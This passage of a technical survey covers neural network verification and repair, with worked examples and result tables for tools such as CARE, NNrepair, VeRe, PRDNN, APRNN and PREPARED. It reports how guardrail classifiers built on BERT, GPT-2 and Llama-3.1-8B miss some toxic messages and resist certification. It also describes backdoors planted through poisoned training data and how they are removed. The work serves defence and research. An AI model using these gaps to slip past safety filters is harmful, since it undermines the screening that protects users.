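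Coarsen needs one call to Marabou for each neuron. StochCoarsen drops random groups of neurons to save calls, and OptAdvPrune uses adversarial attacks to guess which neurons matter before it calls Marabou. For the digit 0, on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to Marabou | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
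| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |

The random method gets most of the benefit with less than a twentieth of the calls. On a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, Coarsen reduced the pattern for one of the two classes from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its test coverage from 81% to 95%.

These networks are tiny by current standards. Geng and colleagues could only estimate the patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 hidden neurons in its dense layers, because no available verifier could check them. Every adversarial image in their tests fell outside the estimated patterns, but an attack designed to keep the image within the pattern might still succeed.

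### Certificates for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier screens the messages going into or out of a language model and flags harmful ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to certify three that they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Small boxes around inputs make little sense for text, and linear bounds become too loose over the many layers of these models, so they considered only the last layer.

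The last layer receives a vector h of hidden features, computes w·h + b and applies the sigmoid function to get a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags a message if its score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic exchanges from a public dataset through each classifier, recorded the vectors h and drew boxes around them. If every point in a box scores above the threshold, the classifier provably flags every message whose features lie in that box.

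Checking a box is simple. The sigmoid always increases, so the score is lowest where w·h + b is lowest. Concretising this formula over the box, as with any linear bound, gives the exact minimum because this part of the network has no ReLU to relax.

Kezins and colleagues tried a single box and a set of smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors, testing each with two thresholds. Each configuration failed because at least one point scored too low.

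They then replaced the boxes with a probabilistic model made of one or more multivariate normal distributions fitted to the vectors, and calculated the probability that a random point from this model scores above the threshold. This is also easy to compute, because if h is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then w·h + b is normally distributed with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between missed toxic messages and false alarms. The "pessimistic" threshold is low enough to catch all 100 toxic messages in a separate test set.

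| Classifier | Coverage at the optimal threshold | Coverage at the pessimistic threshold | Toxic test messages caught at the optimal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |

Lowering the threshold raises BERT's figure from 55% to 100%, but it also makes BERT flag 59 of the 100 harmless test messages, up from 6.

The coverage figures describe the fitted distributions, which may match the real messages poorly. The Llama classifier caught every toxic test message but has a coverage of only 80%, while BERT and GPT-2 caught almost the same number of toxic messages but differ by 35 percentage points in coverage. Coverage is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the classifiers, and the 80% figure is not an estimate of the share of toxic messages that the Llama classifier will catch.

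### Hidden states that no input produces

When a box of hidden features fails to guarantee a label, the failing point may be one that no real input produces. In the original small network, with -3.5 in yB, the box where h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2 includes the point h1 = h2 = 2, where A's margin over B is -0.5. The box therefore fails, although no input in the square produces this point and the network gives label A everywhere in the square.

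A tighter box can solve the problem. In the square, the sum h1 + h2 ranges from 0 to 2 and the difference h1 - h2 from -2 to 2. These limits describe a box rotated by 45 degrees, which excludes the false point. The margin over B is 3.5 minus the sum, so it is at least 1.5, and the margin over C is 2.5 plus the difference, so it is at least 0.5. Kezins and colleagues similarly rotate their boxes to align with the directions in which the vectors vary most, but still no configuration passed.

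Unreachable points don't matter when a box passes, because the proof also covers the reachable points. When a box fails, they make the result inconclusive, much like a negative lower bound on a margin. The problem is especially severe for text. A classifier reads a limited number of words, so there are only finitely many possible messages, and almost every point in the box corresponds to none of them. Every feature also has an extreme value at the worst point (Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features), which is unlikely for a real message. The calculation on the last layer can't determine whether any real message falls in the low-scoring part of the box, and Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing point back into text.

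Other evidence does show that the classifiers miss real toxic messages. Some of the 10,000 toxic exchanges scored far below the thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the published examples are plainly offensive. But running the classifiers on the dataset was enough to show this. A box around all 10,000 vectors includes those of the missed messages, so it must fail whatever else it contains. A box around only the messages the classifier catches would be a more informative test, although a failure would still not show whether the failing points are reachable.

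A failing point may also belong to a harmless message, which the classifier is right not to flag. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the toxic test messages, but its precision was 56%, so it also contained many harmless ones. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 89% but contained 23% of the toxic messages, so even if it had passed, the proof would not have applied to the other 77%.

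The most reliable way to exclude unreachable points is to include the earlier layers in the proof, as Prophecy does when it uses Marabou to search for an actual input, not just a set of activations. This is feasible for small image classifiers, but not yet for a guardrail with billions of parameters. Some repair methods also use boxes of hidden features, as "proxy boxes", to guide changes to the weights.

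## How can bounds and rules show which neurons to change?

A failed proof or a wrongly labelled image shows that a network may need changing, but not which neurons to change. Even a small image classifier can have tens of thousands of neurons, and most of them also help to produce correct labels. Fault localisation means finding the few neurons that can be changed to correct the error without affecting other labels. It also makes the search for new weights easier, because there are fewer to adjust.

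### What faulty examples can show

Most methods study the neurons on inputs that the network gets wrong. The common measures are:

- A gradient gives the rate at which the wrong score changes when one neuron's activation changes slightly.
- Causal analysis sets the neuron to a fixed value, runs the rest of the network on many inputs and averages the wrong score.
- Activation statistics compare the neuron's values on faulty inputs with its values on correct ones.

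The small network with -1.5 in yB shows how much these measures depend on the examples. Suppose every input in the square should get label A. Two of the six inputs used earlier to test a learned rule get label B instead. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0.6, the activations are h1 = 1.6 and h2 = 0.4. At x1 = 1, x2 = -0.6, they are h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 1.6.

| Measure | First faulty input only | Both faulty inputs |
|---|---|---|
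| Gradient of yB | h1: 1, h2: 1 | h1: 1, h2: 1 |
| Average yB with the neuron set to 0 | h1: -1.1, h2: 0.1 | h1: -0.5, h2: -0.5 |
| Average activation on faulty inputs minus average on correct ones | h1: 1.35, h2: 0.08 | h1: 0.75, h2: 0.68 |

The label is B when yB is positive. The first faulty input alone would suggest changing h1, because setting h1 to 0 corrects the label and setting h2 to 0 doesn't. But at the second input, yB is still 0.1 with h1 set to 0, so the label stays B. It takes both inputs for the last two measures to show that the neurons are about equally responsible. The gradient rates the neurons equally with one input or both, but it doesn't show how far either has to change.

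### CARE

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the causal measure in a tool called CARE. For each hidden neuron x, CARE computes the expected misbehaviour E[y | do(x = β)], where y depends on the fault and "do" means forcing x to the value β whatever the input.

One such fault is a backdoor, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. The network then gives the attacker's chosen label to any image that contains a certain trigger, such as a small white square. Here y is the score of that label. The owner of a network usually doesn't know the trigger, so Sun and colleagues had to reconstruct one before they could produce faulty images.

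CARE selects the 10% of neurons with the highest values and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate sets of weights move through the space of possible values, each towards the best set it has found so far and the best set that any of them has found. The best set is the one with the lowest value of

(1 - α)·misbehaviour + α·(1 - accuracy)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of accuracy.

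To test the localisation, they ran the same search on neurons chosen in other ways. The table gives average results for six fairness tasks, three backdoors and three ACAS Xu networks. In the fairness tasks, predictions about people's income, credit or bank deposits depended too much on race, gender or age.

| Neurons adjusted | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness tasks | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
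|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CARE | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | 99.8% |
| Chosen by gradient | 74% | 18 points | 27% | 36% |
| Chosen at random | 74% | 12 points | 6% | 24% |
| All | 68% | 20 points | 36% | 74% |

In the fairness tasks, choosing the right neurons helped by keeping the network accurate. Changing random neurons removed more unfairness than changing the ones CARE chose, but it reduced accuracy eight times as much. For backdoors, whether the repair worked at all depended on which neurons were changed. The comparison slightly disadvantages the search over all neurons, which had only as much time as CARE and didn't converge.

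Sun and colleagues say that gradients did worse because they capture correlation instead of causation. But a gradient does measure the effect of a very small change to a neuron. Gradients more likely did worse because repairs often move a neuron far enough for its effect to change, for example when a later ReLU switches off.

CARE tests its repairs on sampled inputs. One of the three repaired ACAS Xu networks still violated its safety property on 0.65% of the 10,000 counterexamples used to test it.

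### NNrepair and rules for the right label

Inputs that a network labels correctly are usually much easier to collect than inputs it gets wrong. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses the inputs the network gets right to learn, as Prophecy does, a rule for each label about which neurons in one layer are on or off. When an input gets the wrong label, NNrepair compares the input's activations with the rule for the right label and marks the neurons that differ.

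Their example is a network with two hidden layers and two classes, 0 and 1:

- p1 = ReLU(-x1 + 2·x2) and p2 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + x2)
- q1 = ReLU(2·p1 - 1.5·p2) and q2 = ReLU(-0.5·p1 + 3·p2)
- y0 = -1.5·q1 + 2·q2 and y1 = 2.5·q1 + 1.5·q2

The network correctly gives label 0 to the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), and label 1 to (0, 1) and (-1, 1). The input (1.5, 2) should get label 0, but both scores are about 12.69, and the network gives label 1 in a tie.

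For both correct inputs with label 0, q1 is off and q2 is on. This gives the rule "if q1 is off and q2 is on, the label is 0." At (1.5, 2), q1 is 0.875 and q2 is 7, so both are on, and NNrepair marks q1 as faulty.

NNrepair then chooses which of the two weights into q1 to change. For each weight, it calculates the average magnitude of the weight times its input on the faulty examples, then subtracts the same average on the correct ones. The weight from p1 scores 5 - 3 = 2. The weight from p2 scores higher, at 4.125 - 1.3125 ≈ 2.81, so NNrepair changes that one.

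To switch q1 off at (1.5, 2), the new weight w must satisfy 2·2.5 + w·2.75 ≤ 0, so w can be at most about -1.82. NNrepair passes this condition to a constraint solver, together with conditions that keep q1 off at (1, 1) and (1, 0). The solver changes the weight from -1.5 to -1.9. At (1.5, 2), q1 is now 0, y0 is 14 and y1 is 10.5, so the label is 0. The four correct inputs keep their labels.

The rule is also provably true in this network, because when q1 is 0 and q2 is positive, y0 = 2·q2 is greater than y1 = 1.5·q2. NNrepair doesn't prove the rules it learns for larger networks.

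The first repair introduces a new error. Usman and colleagues' second faulty input, (0.6, 1), should get label 1, but the repaired network gives it label 0. With the original weight of -1.5, its scores are y0 = 5.125 and y1 = 6.925, so the original network labelled it correctly. The rules can't help here, because (0.6, 1) switches on the same neurons as (0, 1), which the network labels correctly. NNrepair therefore changes the last layer directly, raising the weight from q2 to y1 from 1.5 to 1.6. This corrects the label and keeps the other five labels right.

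For larger networks, NNrepair computes a separate repair for each class, then merges the repairs or combines the labels they give. The table shows the best gains in accuracy on the images it was meant to correct, in percentage points:

| Images | Inner layer, using rules | Last layer, without rules |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST with a backdoor trigger | 1.81 | 45.56 |
| MNIST with adversarial changes | 3.87 | 10.40 |
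| CIFAR-10 with a backdoor trigger | 0.81 | 3.77 |

The largest gain, from 10.38% to 55.94% accuracy, therefore came from a repair that did not use the rules. That repair also lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points. On adversarial CIFAR-10 images, repair with the rules did better than last-layer repair, but both gains were under two points. In the CARE paper's comparison, NNrepair reduced backdoor success by only 19.3% on average, compared with 99.9% for CARE.

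### VeRe and the effect of a whole range of values

Bounds cover every value in a range, so they provide information that a few examples can't. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) use them for fault localisation in *VeRe*. They argue that gradient and causal methods rely too heavily on good examples of faulty behaviour and on rules of thumb for choosing layers and neurons. Their tool uses linear relaxation to calculate each neuron's "repair significance", then optimises the weights of the neurons it identifies as faulty.

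The NNrepair network shows how relaxation can produce such a score, although VeRe's formula may differ. With the original weights, the margin of class 0 over class 1 is 0.5·q2 - 4·q1, which is 0 at the faulty input (1.5, 2). We let one neuron take any value from 0 to twice its current value, keep the other neuron in its layer fixed, and use backward substitution to bound the margin from below.

For p1, the range is 0 to 5. The pre-activation of q1 then lies between -4.125 and 5.875, so q1 is unstable, and its upper line works out as 1.175·p1. The pre-activation of q2 stays positive, so q2 = 8.25 - 0.5·p1 exactly. The margin is therefore at least

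0.5·(8.25 - 0.5·p1) - 4·1.175·p1 = 4.125 - 4.95·p1

The same calculation for all four neurons gives:

| Neuron | Current value | Gradient of the margin | Lower bound on the margin | Highest value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2.5 | -8.25 | 4.125 - 4.95·p1 | 4.1 |
| p2 | 2.75 | 7.5 | 5.14·p2 - 20.6 | 7.6 |
| q1 | 0.875 | -4 | 3.5 - 4·q1 | 3.5 |
| q2 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5·q2 - 3.5 | 3.5 |

The last column can serve as the score. It is the largest margin that changing this neuron alone is guaranteed to achieve within its range. The gradient would choose p1, because lowering it slightly raises the margin fastest. But once p1 falls to about 2.06, q1 is off, and lowering p1 further hardly helps. The bounds take the whole range into account and favour p2. (A different choice of ranges could change the order.)

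The same bound gives a target range for the neuron. The bound is positive when p2 is above about 4.02, so any value of p2 between that threshold and 5.5 provably corrects the label of (1.5, 2). The remaining task is to find weights that move p2 into this range without harming the network's results on other inputs. For example, increasing the weight on the connection between x2 and p2 from 1 to 1.65 gives p2 = 4.05.

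That change keeps the labels of the four correct inputs but, like NNrepair's first repair, changes the label of (0.6, 1) from 1 to 0. A weight of 1.1 would have been enough to correct (1.5, 2) while keeping the other five labels right. The relaxation is loose, so the target range starts at 4.02, although the margin is positive whenever p2 exceeds 2.75. An optimiser therefore has to weigh the target against the network's accuracy on other inputs rather than treat it as a strict requirement.

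Bounds used in this way guide the search but don't certify the repaired network. Each bound holds only if a single neuron changes, and here it applies to a single input. Changing a weight into p2 changes p2 at nearly every input, and a repair may adjust many neurons at once. A verifier would have to compute new bounds with the new weights to prove the repaired network is correct on a region.

In 2024, Ma and colleagues reported that VeRe reduced the success rate of backdoors from 98.47% to 0.38% on average, with an average performance drop of 0.9%. It also repaired all 36 safety tasks, with an average generalisation of 99.87%. Because that average is below 100%, at least one repaired network still got some similar faulty inputs wrong, so not all the repairs guaranteed safety. CARE had already reduced backdoor success from over 98% to under 1% on its own test networks, which leaves little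 room for improvement on that measure.

### Checking each repair with DeepPoly

An earlier method uses bounds to decide where a repair is needed and whether it has worked, but chooses the neurons by gradient. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, proceed as follows:

1. Try to prove the property with DeepPoly. If the proof fails, split the input set in two and try again on each part, as far as the verifier allows.
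2. For a part that still fails, find a counterexample.
3. Compute how strongly each neuron affects the error at the counterexample, and choose the neuron with the largest gradient.
4. Replace this neuron's output with a constant, shifted slightly from its value at the counterexample in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Check the counterexample, then run DeepPoly on the whole part. If the proof fails, return to step 3.

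One counterexample is usually enough because the parts are small and the faulty inputs within each part are similar. This produces a set of modified networks, each for one part of the input set. A gate sends each new input to the network for its part, or to the original network if that part needed no repair. When the last step succeeds, it proves the property for that part, which is a stronger result than CARE or NNrepair provides.

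Dong and colleagues tested the method on 36 ACAS Xu tasks. They repaired 98.46% of the parts on average, and every part in 32 of the tasks. Each repair changed about three of the 300 neurons. On random inputs where the original network already satisfied the property, the repaired network gave the same advice 97.5% of the time. A repair took about six minutes on average, nearly all of it spent on verification.

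Dong and colleagues also repaired small image classifiers so that changing an image within a fixed limit would not alter its label, with success rates between 84% and 100%, depending on the network. These repairs work only because the gate restricts them to the images they were made for. When they used the modified networks on the whole test set instead, the largest MNIST network kept 66% of its original accuracy and the largest CIFAR-10 network kept 60%.

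### Shapley values

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a repair tool that uses no verifier. SHARPEN is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a game among its players. A player's share is the average change in the result when that player joins each possible group of the others. In SHARPEN, the players are neurons and the result is a score. Exact Shapley values would take far too long to compute, so SHARPEN estimates them in a single backward pass through the network.

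To locate a backdoor, SHARPEN computes these values for the same triggered image in the faulty network and in a clean version of it. It first selects the layers where the values differ most, then the neurons within those layers. An evolutionary search adjusts these neurons' weights by testing random changes and concentrating on the kinds that work best. The search needs no gradients, so it isn't limited to ReLU networks.

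The need for a clean version is a serious limitation. The experiments used the network from before the attack as the clean version, and anyone who still has that network could use it instead of repairing the attacked one.

SHARPEN is much faster than CARE, which has to test each neuron separately. On VGG16, a large image classifier, SHARPEN found the neurons to change in 12 seconds, while CARE took more than nine hours, and even after that its repair hardly reduced the backdoor's success. On the same network, SHARPEN almost eliminated one type of backdoor but reduced accuracy by 11%, and another type still succeeded on about 13% of images after the repair.

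The choice of neurons again mattered most for backdoors. On a smaller classifier, adjusting random neurons reduced a backdoor's success by 0.5%, while adjusting the neurons that SHARPEN chose reduced it by 99%. For racial bias in income predictions, the reductions were 36% and 91%. Adjusting random neurons also improved fairness in the CARE experiments, which may mean that bias involves many neurons and a backdoor only a few.

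The SHARPEN paper mentions VeRe but doesn't compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether Shapley values or bounds are better for identifying which neurons to change. Average accuracy may also hide some of the damage from a repair. *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (2024) warns that repaired networks can become much less accurate on some classes than on others, or easier to attack.

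## How can repair be written as a linear program?

After choosing which neurons or which layer to change, a repair tool must find the new weights. CARE and SHARPEN search for them by repeated trial, which doesn't guarantee that the repair will succeed or that it will be small. A linear program would offer both guarantees, because a solver finds the smallest change that satisfies a set of linear constraints or proves that there is none. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, which makes repair hard to write as a linear program.

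### Why hidden weights are difficult

Repairing the last layer is easy to write as a linear program. For a fixed input, h1 and h2 in the small network are constants, so each score is linear in the weights that multiply them.

A weight in a hidden layer affects the output through a ReLU. In the version with -1.5 in yB, A's margin over B is -0.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.6. If the weight from x1 to z1 changes from 1 to w, then z1 = w + 0.6, h2 stays at 0.4, and the margin is 1.1 - ReLU(w + 0.6). As w falls, the margin rises linearly until w reaches -0.6, where h1 reaches 0. Lowering w further leaves the margin at 1.1.

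One such bend is easy to handle, but in a deep network an early weight can switch many later neurons on or off, and each switch adds a bend. Changing two layers at once also multiplies unknown weights by each other. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that region repair lies in a complexity class one level above NP if the new weights must come from a finite grid.

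The bends disappear if we fix the mode of each ReLU. Suppose we require h1 to stay on, which means w ≥ -0.6. The margin is then exactly 0.5 - w, and the smallest change that raises it to 0.1 is to lower w from 1 to 0.4.

### PRDNN and its two channels

Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, keeps the modes fixed by copying the network into two channels:

- The activation channel keeps the original weights. Its only purpose is to determine which ReLUs are on.
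- The value channel computes the output. Each of its neurons passes on its weighted sum if the matching neuron in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero otherwise.

Before the repair, both channels have the same weights, so the two-channel network computes the same function as the original. PRDNN then changes one layer of the value channel. This can't affect the modes, so for any given input the output is linear in the new weights.

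Sotoudeh and Thakur demonstrate this on a network with one input. For positive inputs, only two of its hidden neurons matter:

- h2 = ReLU(x) and h3 = ReLU(x - 1)
- y = -h2 + h3

The output is -0.5 at x = 0.5 and -1 at x = 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between -1 and -0.8 and the second to between -0.2 and 0. Let Δ2 and Δ3 be the changes to the weights into h2 and h3, and Δ4 the change to h3's bias. Only h2 is on at the first input, and both neurons are on at the second:

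- at x = 0.5, y = -0.5 - 0.5·Δ2
- at x = 1.5, y = -1 - 1.5·Δ2 + 1.5·Δ3 + Δ4

Δ2 must be at least 0.6 to satisfy the constraint on the first output. That change alone would lower the second output to -1.9, so 1.5·Δ3 + Δ4 must add at least 1.7. Changing the weight by Δ3 has more effect than changing the bias by the same amount, because the weight is multiplied by the input, 1.5. The repair with the smallest total change is therefore Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 ≈ 1.13 and Δ4 = 0, which makes the outputs -0.8 and -0.2.

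These weights would not work in an ordinary network. At x = 0.5, the pre-activation of h3 would be about 2.13·0.5 - 1 = 0.07, so h3 would switch on and raise the output to -0.73, which is too high. In the two-channel network, h3 stays off until x = 1, where it jumps from 0 to 1.13 and the output jumps from -1.6 to about -0.47. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) criticises PRDNN for making networks discontinuous in this way.

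Both repaired outputs lie exactly on their limits, which is typical of the smallest solution. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding could push an output past its limit, so it is sensible to set the limits slightly tighter than necessary.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that, for a chosen layer, PRDNN either returns the smallest change to the value channel's weights that meets the requirements or shows that no change to that layer can meet them. Size is measured by the total change to the weights or by the largest single change, so the smallest repair may alter more of the network's other labels than a larger one would.

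### From points to regions

A linear region is a set of inputs for which every ReLU keeps the same mode, so the network is linear there. Changing the value channel does not move the borders of these regions. If a linear function stays within given limits at the corners of a polytope, it stays within them everywhere on the polytope. PRDNN therefore cuts the input set along the borders of the linear regions and repairs the network at the corners of the pieces.

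Suppose the output in the example should stay between -0.8 and -0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 makes the corners 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 is included twice, once for each side, because the repaired network's output may jump there. The smallest repair changes one number, Δ2 = -0.2. The output is then -0.4, -0.8 and -0.7 at the three points and stays within the limits between them.

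Point repair also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which PRDNN replaces with a tangent at each repaired input. Region repair needs a piecewise linear network and a list of its linear regions. Since a network can have exponentially many regions, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired networks only on lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space.

PRDNN's largest point repair involved 752 photographs that commonly mislead image classifiers. It tried to correct SqueezeNet, a classifier with about 728,000 parameters, by changing one layer at a time. Of the ten layers tried, seven could be changed to classify all the photographs correctly. PRDNN proved that two others allowed no such repair, and ran out of time on the last. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network took more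 than an hour and lowered accuracy by at least 13 points.

For the foggy digits, they repaired 100 lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version, with 16,024 corners in total. Changing the second of the three layers raised accuracy on foggy test images from 19.5% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning with one learning rate lowered accuracy on clean images by 31 points, but with another it lowered it by only 3.2 points and reached 79.5% on foggy ones. PRDNN's clear advantage here is its guarantee for every image on the lines, which fine-tuning on samples can't give.

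PRDNN took 21 seconds to repair an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional safety property. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices and made none of 5,466 correct inputs incorrect. But the 290 remaining counterexamples show that the property was still false outside the slices.

### APRNN keeps the original architecture

APRNN, the tool introduced in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), repairs an ordinary network without the second channel. It changes the network's weights and adds constraints to the linear program that keep each ReLU in a chosen mode at the repaired inputs.

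In the one-input example, h3 must stay off at x = 0.5, which means 0.5·(1 + Δ3) - 1 + Δ4 ≤ 0. PRDNN's solution breaks this constraint. If only the same numbers may change, the smallest repair is now Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 = 1.2 and Δ4 = -0.1. An ordinary network with these weights gives the required -0.8 and -0.2.

APRNN can also change the biases of later layers, which creates no products of unknown weights. In the example, lowering the output by a constant 0.3 and raising the weight into h3 by about 0.73 is enough. This reduces the total change from 1.9 to 1.03, less than PRDNN's 1.73.

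Repairing only the corners of a region can fail. Tao and colleagues give an example of a network whose output should not exceed 0.4 for x between 1.5 and 3. After they repaired the endpoints, the network gave 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.53 at x = 2, where a neuron switches on. APRNN first changes the weights so that this neuron stays off up to x = 3. The network is then linear on the whole interval, so repairing the endpoints is enough.

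APRNN therefore doesn't need to list linear regions, and it can handle regions with more than two dimensions. Tao and colleagues divided the input space covered by five ACAS Xu safety properties into 27,600 pieces and repaired a network on all of them in 102 seconds. On ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters, APRNN corrected 50 misclassified photographs in 49 minutes and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while PRDNN ran out of memory.

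The method needs a list of the box's corners. If every pixel of an MNIST image may vary independently, the box has 2^784 corners. The largest box that Tao and colleagues repaired let 16 pixels vary, which gives 65,536 corners, and the repair took more than three and a half hours.

Keeping the modes fixed also excludes some repairs, so APRNN can fail when a repair exists, and the repair it finds is the smallest only among those that keep the modes it chose. It works badly with smooth activation functions, because it has to push neurons into ranges where the function is linear or nearly so. On a small MNIST network with GELU, correcting 100 foggy digits lowered accuracy on clean digits by 42 points.

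### REASSURE adds a local patch

PRDNN and APRNN change weights that affect many inputs. Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds a small network for each faulty linear region. The added network consists of a patch and a support network. The patch is a linear function that corrects the output in the region. The support network's output is 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, which switches the patch off.

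In the small network with -1.5 in yB, both hidden neurons are on where x1 is greater than the absolute value of x2. In this region, A's margin over B is 1.5 - 2·x1, which falls to -0.5. A patch that subtracts 0.6 from yB raises the minimum margin to 0.1. Two neighbouring regions, each with only one neuron on, also contain faulty inputs near the corners of the square, and each needs its own patch.

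To find a patch p(x) = c·x + d, REASSURE has to bound the patch's worst case over the region while c and d are still unknown. Fu and Li use linear programming duality because the region may have too many corners to check each one. For one input between 0 and 1, the largest value of c·x is c if c is positive and 0 otherwise. Any number q with q ≥ c and q ≥ 0 is an upper bound, and the smallest such q equals the maximum. These two constraints are linear in c and q and do not involve x. Duality provides similar constraints for any polytope, with one unknown for each side.

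ProF, a fairness repair tool described in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), also uses duality. It first computes interval bounds on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. It then replaces the search for the worst case in a polytope with the dual problem, so a single program can solve for the change to the weights.

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE corrects a faulty region with the smallest possible maximum change to the output. Linear regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs. Neighbouring regions that were correct remain correct if the support network's output falls steeply enough. On a simplified collision-avoidance network, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions and left accuracy almost unchanged at 97.8%, while PRDNN's repair reduced it to 85.6%.

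Tao and colleagues dispute that REASSURE is sound when it repairs several points or areas. They found that if two points in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, the tool returns a faulty network instead of reporting that it can't repair both.

Because the changes are so local, REASSURE rarely helps with similar inputs. Tao and colleagues repaired a nine-layer MNIST network on 100 foggy digits and compared the tools with a simple table of corrected answers:

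| Tool | Accuracy lost on clean digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.4 points | 24.7 points | 372 seconds |
| PRDNN | 3.9 points | 6.6 points | 15 seconds |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 15,356 seconds |
| Table of answers | 0 | 0 | under 1 second |

By these measures, REASSURE did no better than the table. Its patches cover the linear region around each repaired image, but those regions apparently contained no other test images. In Fu and Li's own MNIST test, repairing 100 misread images from the 10,000-image test set raised accuracy from 98% to 99%, the same gain as correcting those 100 images alone.

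The patches also make the network much larger. In another test by Tao and colleagues, patching 500 regions increased a network from about 150,000 to 318 million parameters, and classifying one image then took a minute. Fu and Li suggest adding patches at a later layer, where there are fewer values to handle. Each patch then covers a region of features rather than a region of images, so it may affect images that look quite different.

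### Bounds that are linear in the new weights

Robustness to small pixel changes is the most common property in verification, but none of these tools can repair it over a full image. PRDNN and REASSURE would have to find every faulty linear region in the box of allowed pixel values, and APRNN would have to list the box's corners. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids both with a tool called PREPARED, which bounds the output over the whole box by formulas that are linear in the new weights.

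The usual relaxation of a ReLU is unsuitable for this. Its upper line, u(z - l)/(u - l), depends on the numbers l and u, which change with the weights. Numbers that were valid for every possible choice of weights would be far too loose. PREPARED makes the ends of each neuron's range unknowns in the linear program, alongside the weights:

1. In the first layer that it may edit, each input x lies between two known numbers, xl and xu. For an unknown weight w, the product w·x is at most V if V ≥ w·xl and V ≥ w·xu. Adding these limits and the bias gives an upper limit on the pre-activation. Lower limits work the same way with the inequalities reversed.
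2. After a ReLU, the activation is at most U if U ≥ 0 and U is at least the upper limit on the pre-activation. For the lower limit, PREPARED multiplies the lower limit on the pre-activation by a constant between 0 and 1, chosen in advance.
3. In later layers, the ranges are themselves unknown, so multiplying them by unknown weights would not be linear. PREPARED keeps those weights fixed and changes only the biases.
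4. The program requires the limits on the output to satisfy the property, and minimises the change to the weights and biases.

The first step needs only four inequalities for each weight, two for the upper limit and two for the lower, whereas a list of corners would double with each additional input. The whole program grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

We can use this method to repair the small network with -1.5 in yB so that every input in the square gets label A. Suppose only the four weights in the first layer may change. Each input lies between -1 and 1, so each product is at most the size of its weight, and each activation is at most the sum of two such sizes. At first these sums are both 2, so A's margin over B is at least 1.5 - 2 - 2 = -2.5. To raise this lower bound to 0.1 while keeping the largest change to any single weight as small as possible, the program reduces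 all four weights from size 1 to size 0.35. Each activation is then at most 0.7. A's margin over C is at least 1.8, so both margins are positive, which proves that every input in the square gets label A.

The repair is larger than necessary. The two activations can't both be largest at the same input, so the true maximum of h1 + h2 with weights of size s is 2s, and a size of 0.7 would have been enough. PREPARED's limits are exact for each weighted sum on its own, but carrying them from layer to layer here amounts to interval arithmetic with unknown weights.

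Any solution to the program comes with its own proof, so no verifier has to check it afterwards. If there is no solution, a repair may still exist that the bounds are too loose to certify. The program finds the smallest change that these bounds can certify, but a smaller change may also work.

### What PREPARED could repair

Tao and Thakur first tested PREPARED on networks from the 2022 verification competition, each of which violated a given property. They compared it with two loops that alternate between an existing repair method and a verifier until the network passes. One loop used APRNN and the other used DL2, a training method that penalises violations.

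| Task | Problems | PREPARED | DL2 loop | APRNN loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violated property | 423 | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All properties of a network | 66 | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED took at most 45 seconds for each single-property repair. The competition provides no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show whether the repaired networks were still useful. Even a network that always gives the same output can satisfy many safety properties.

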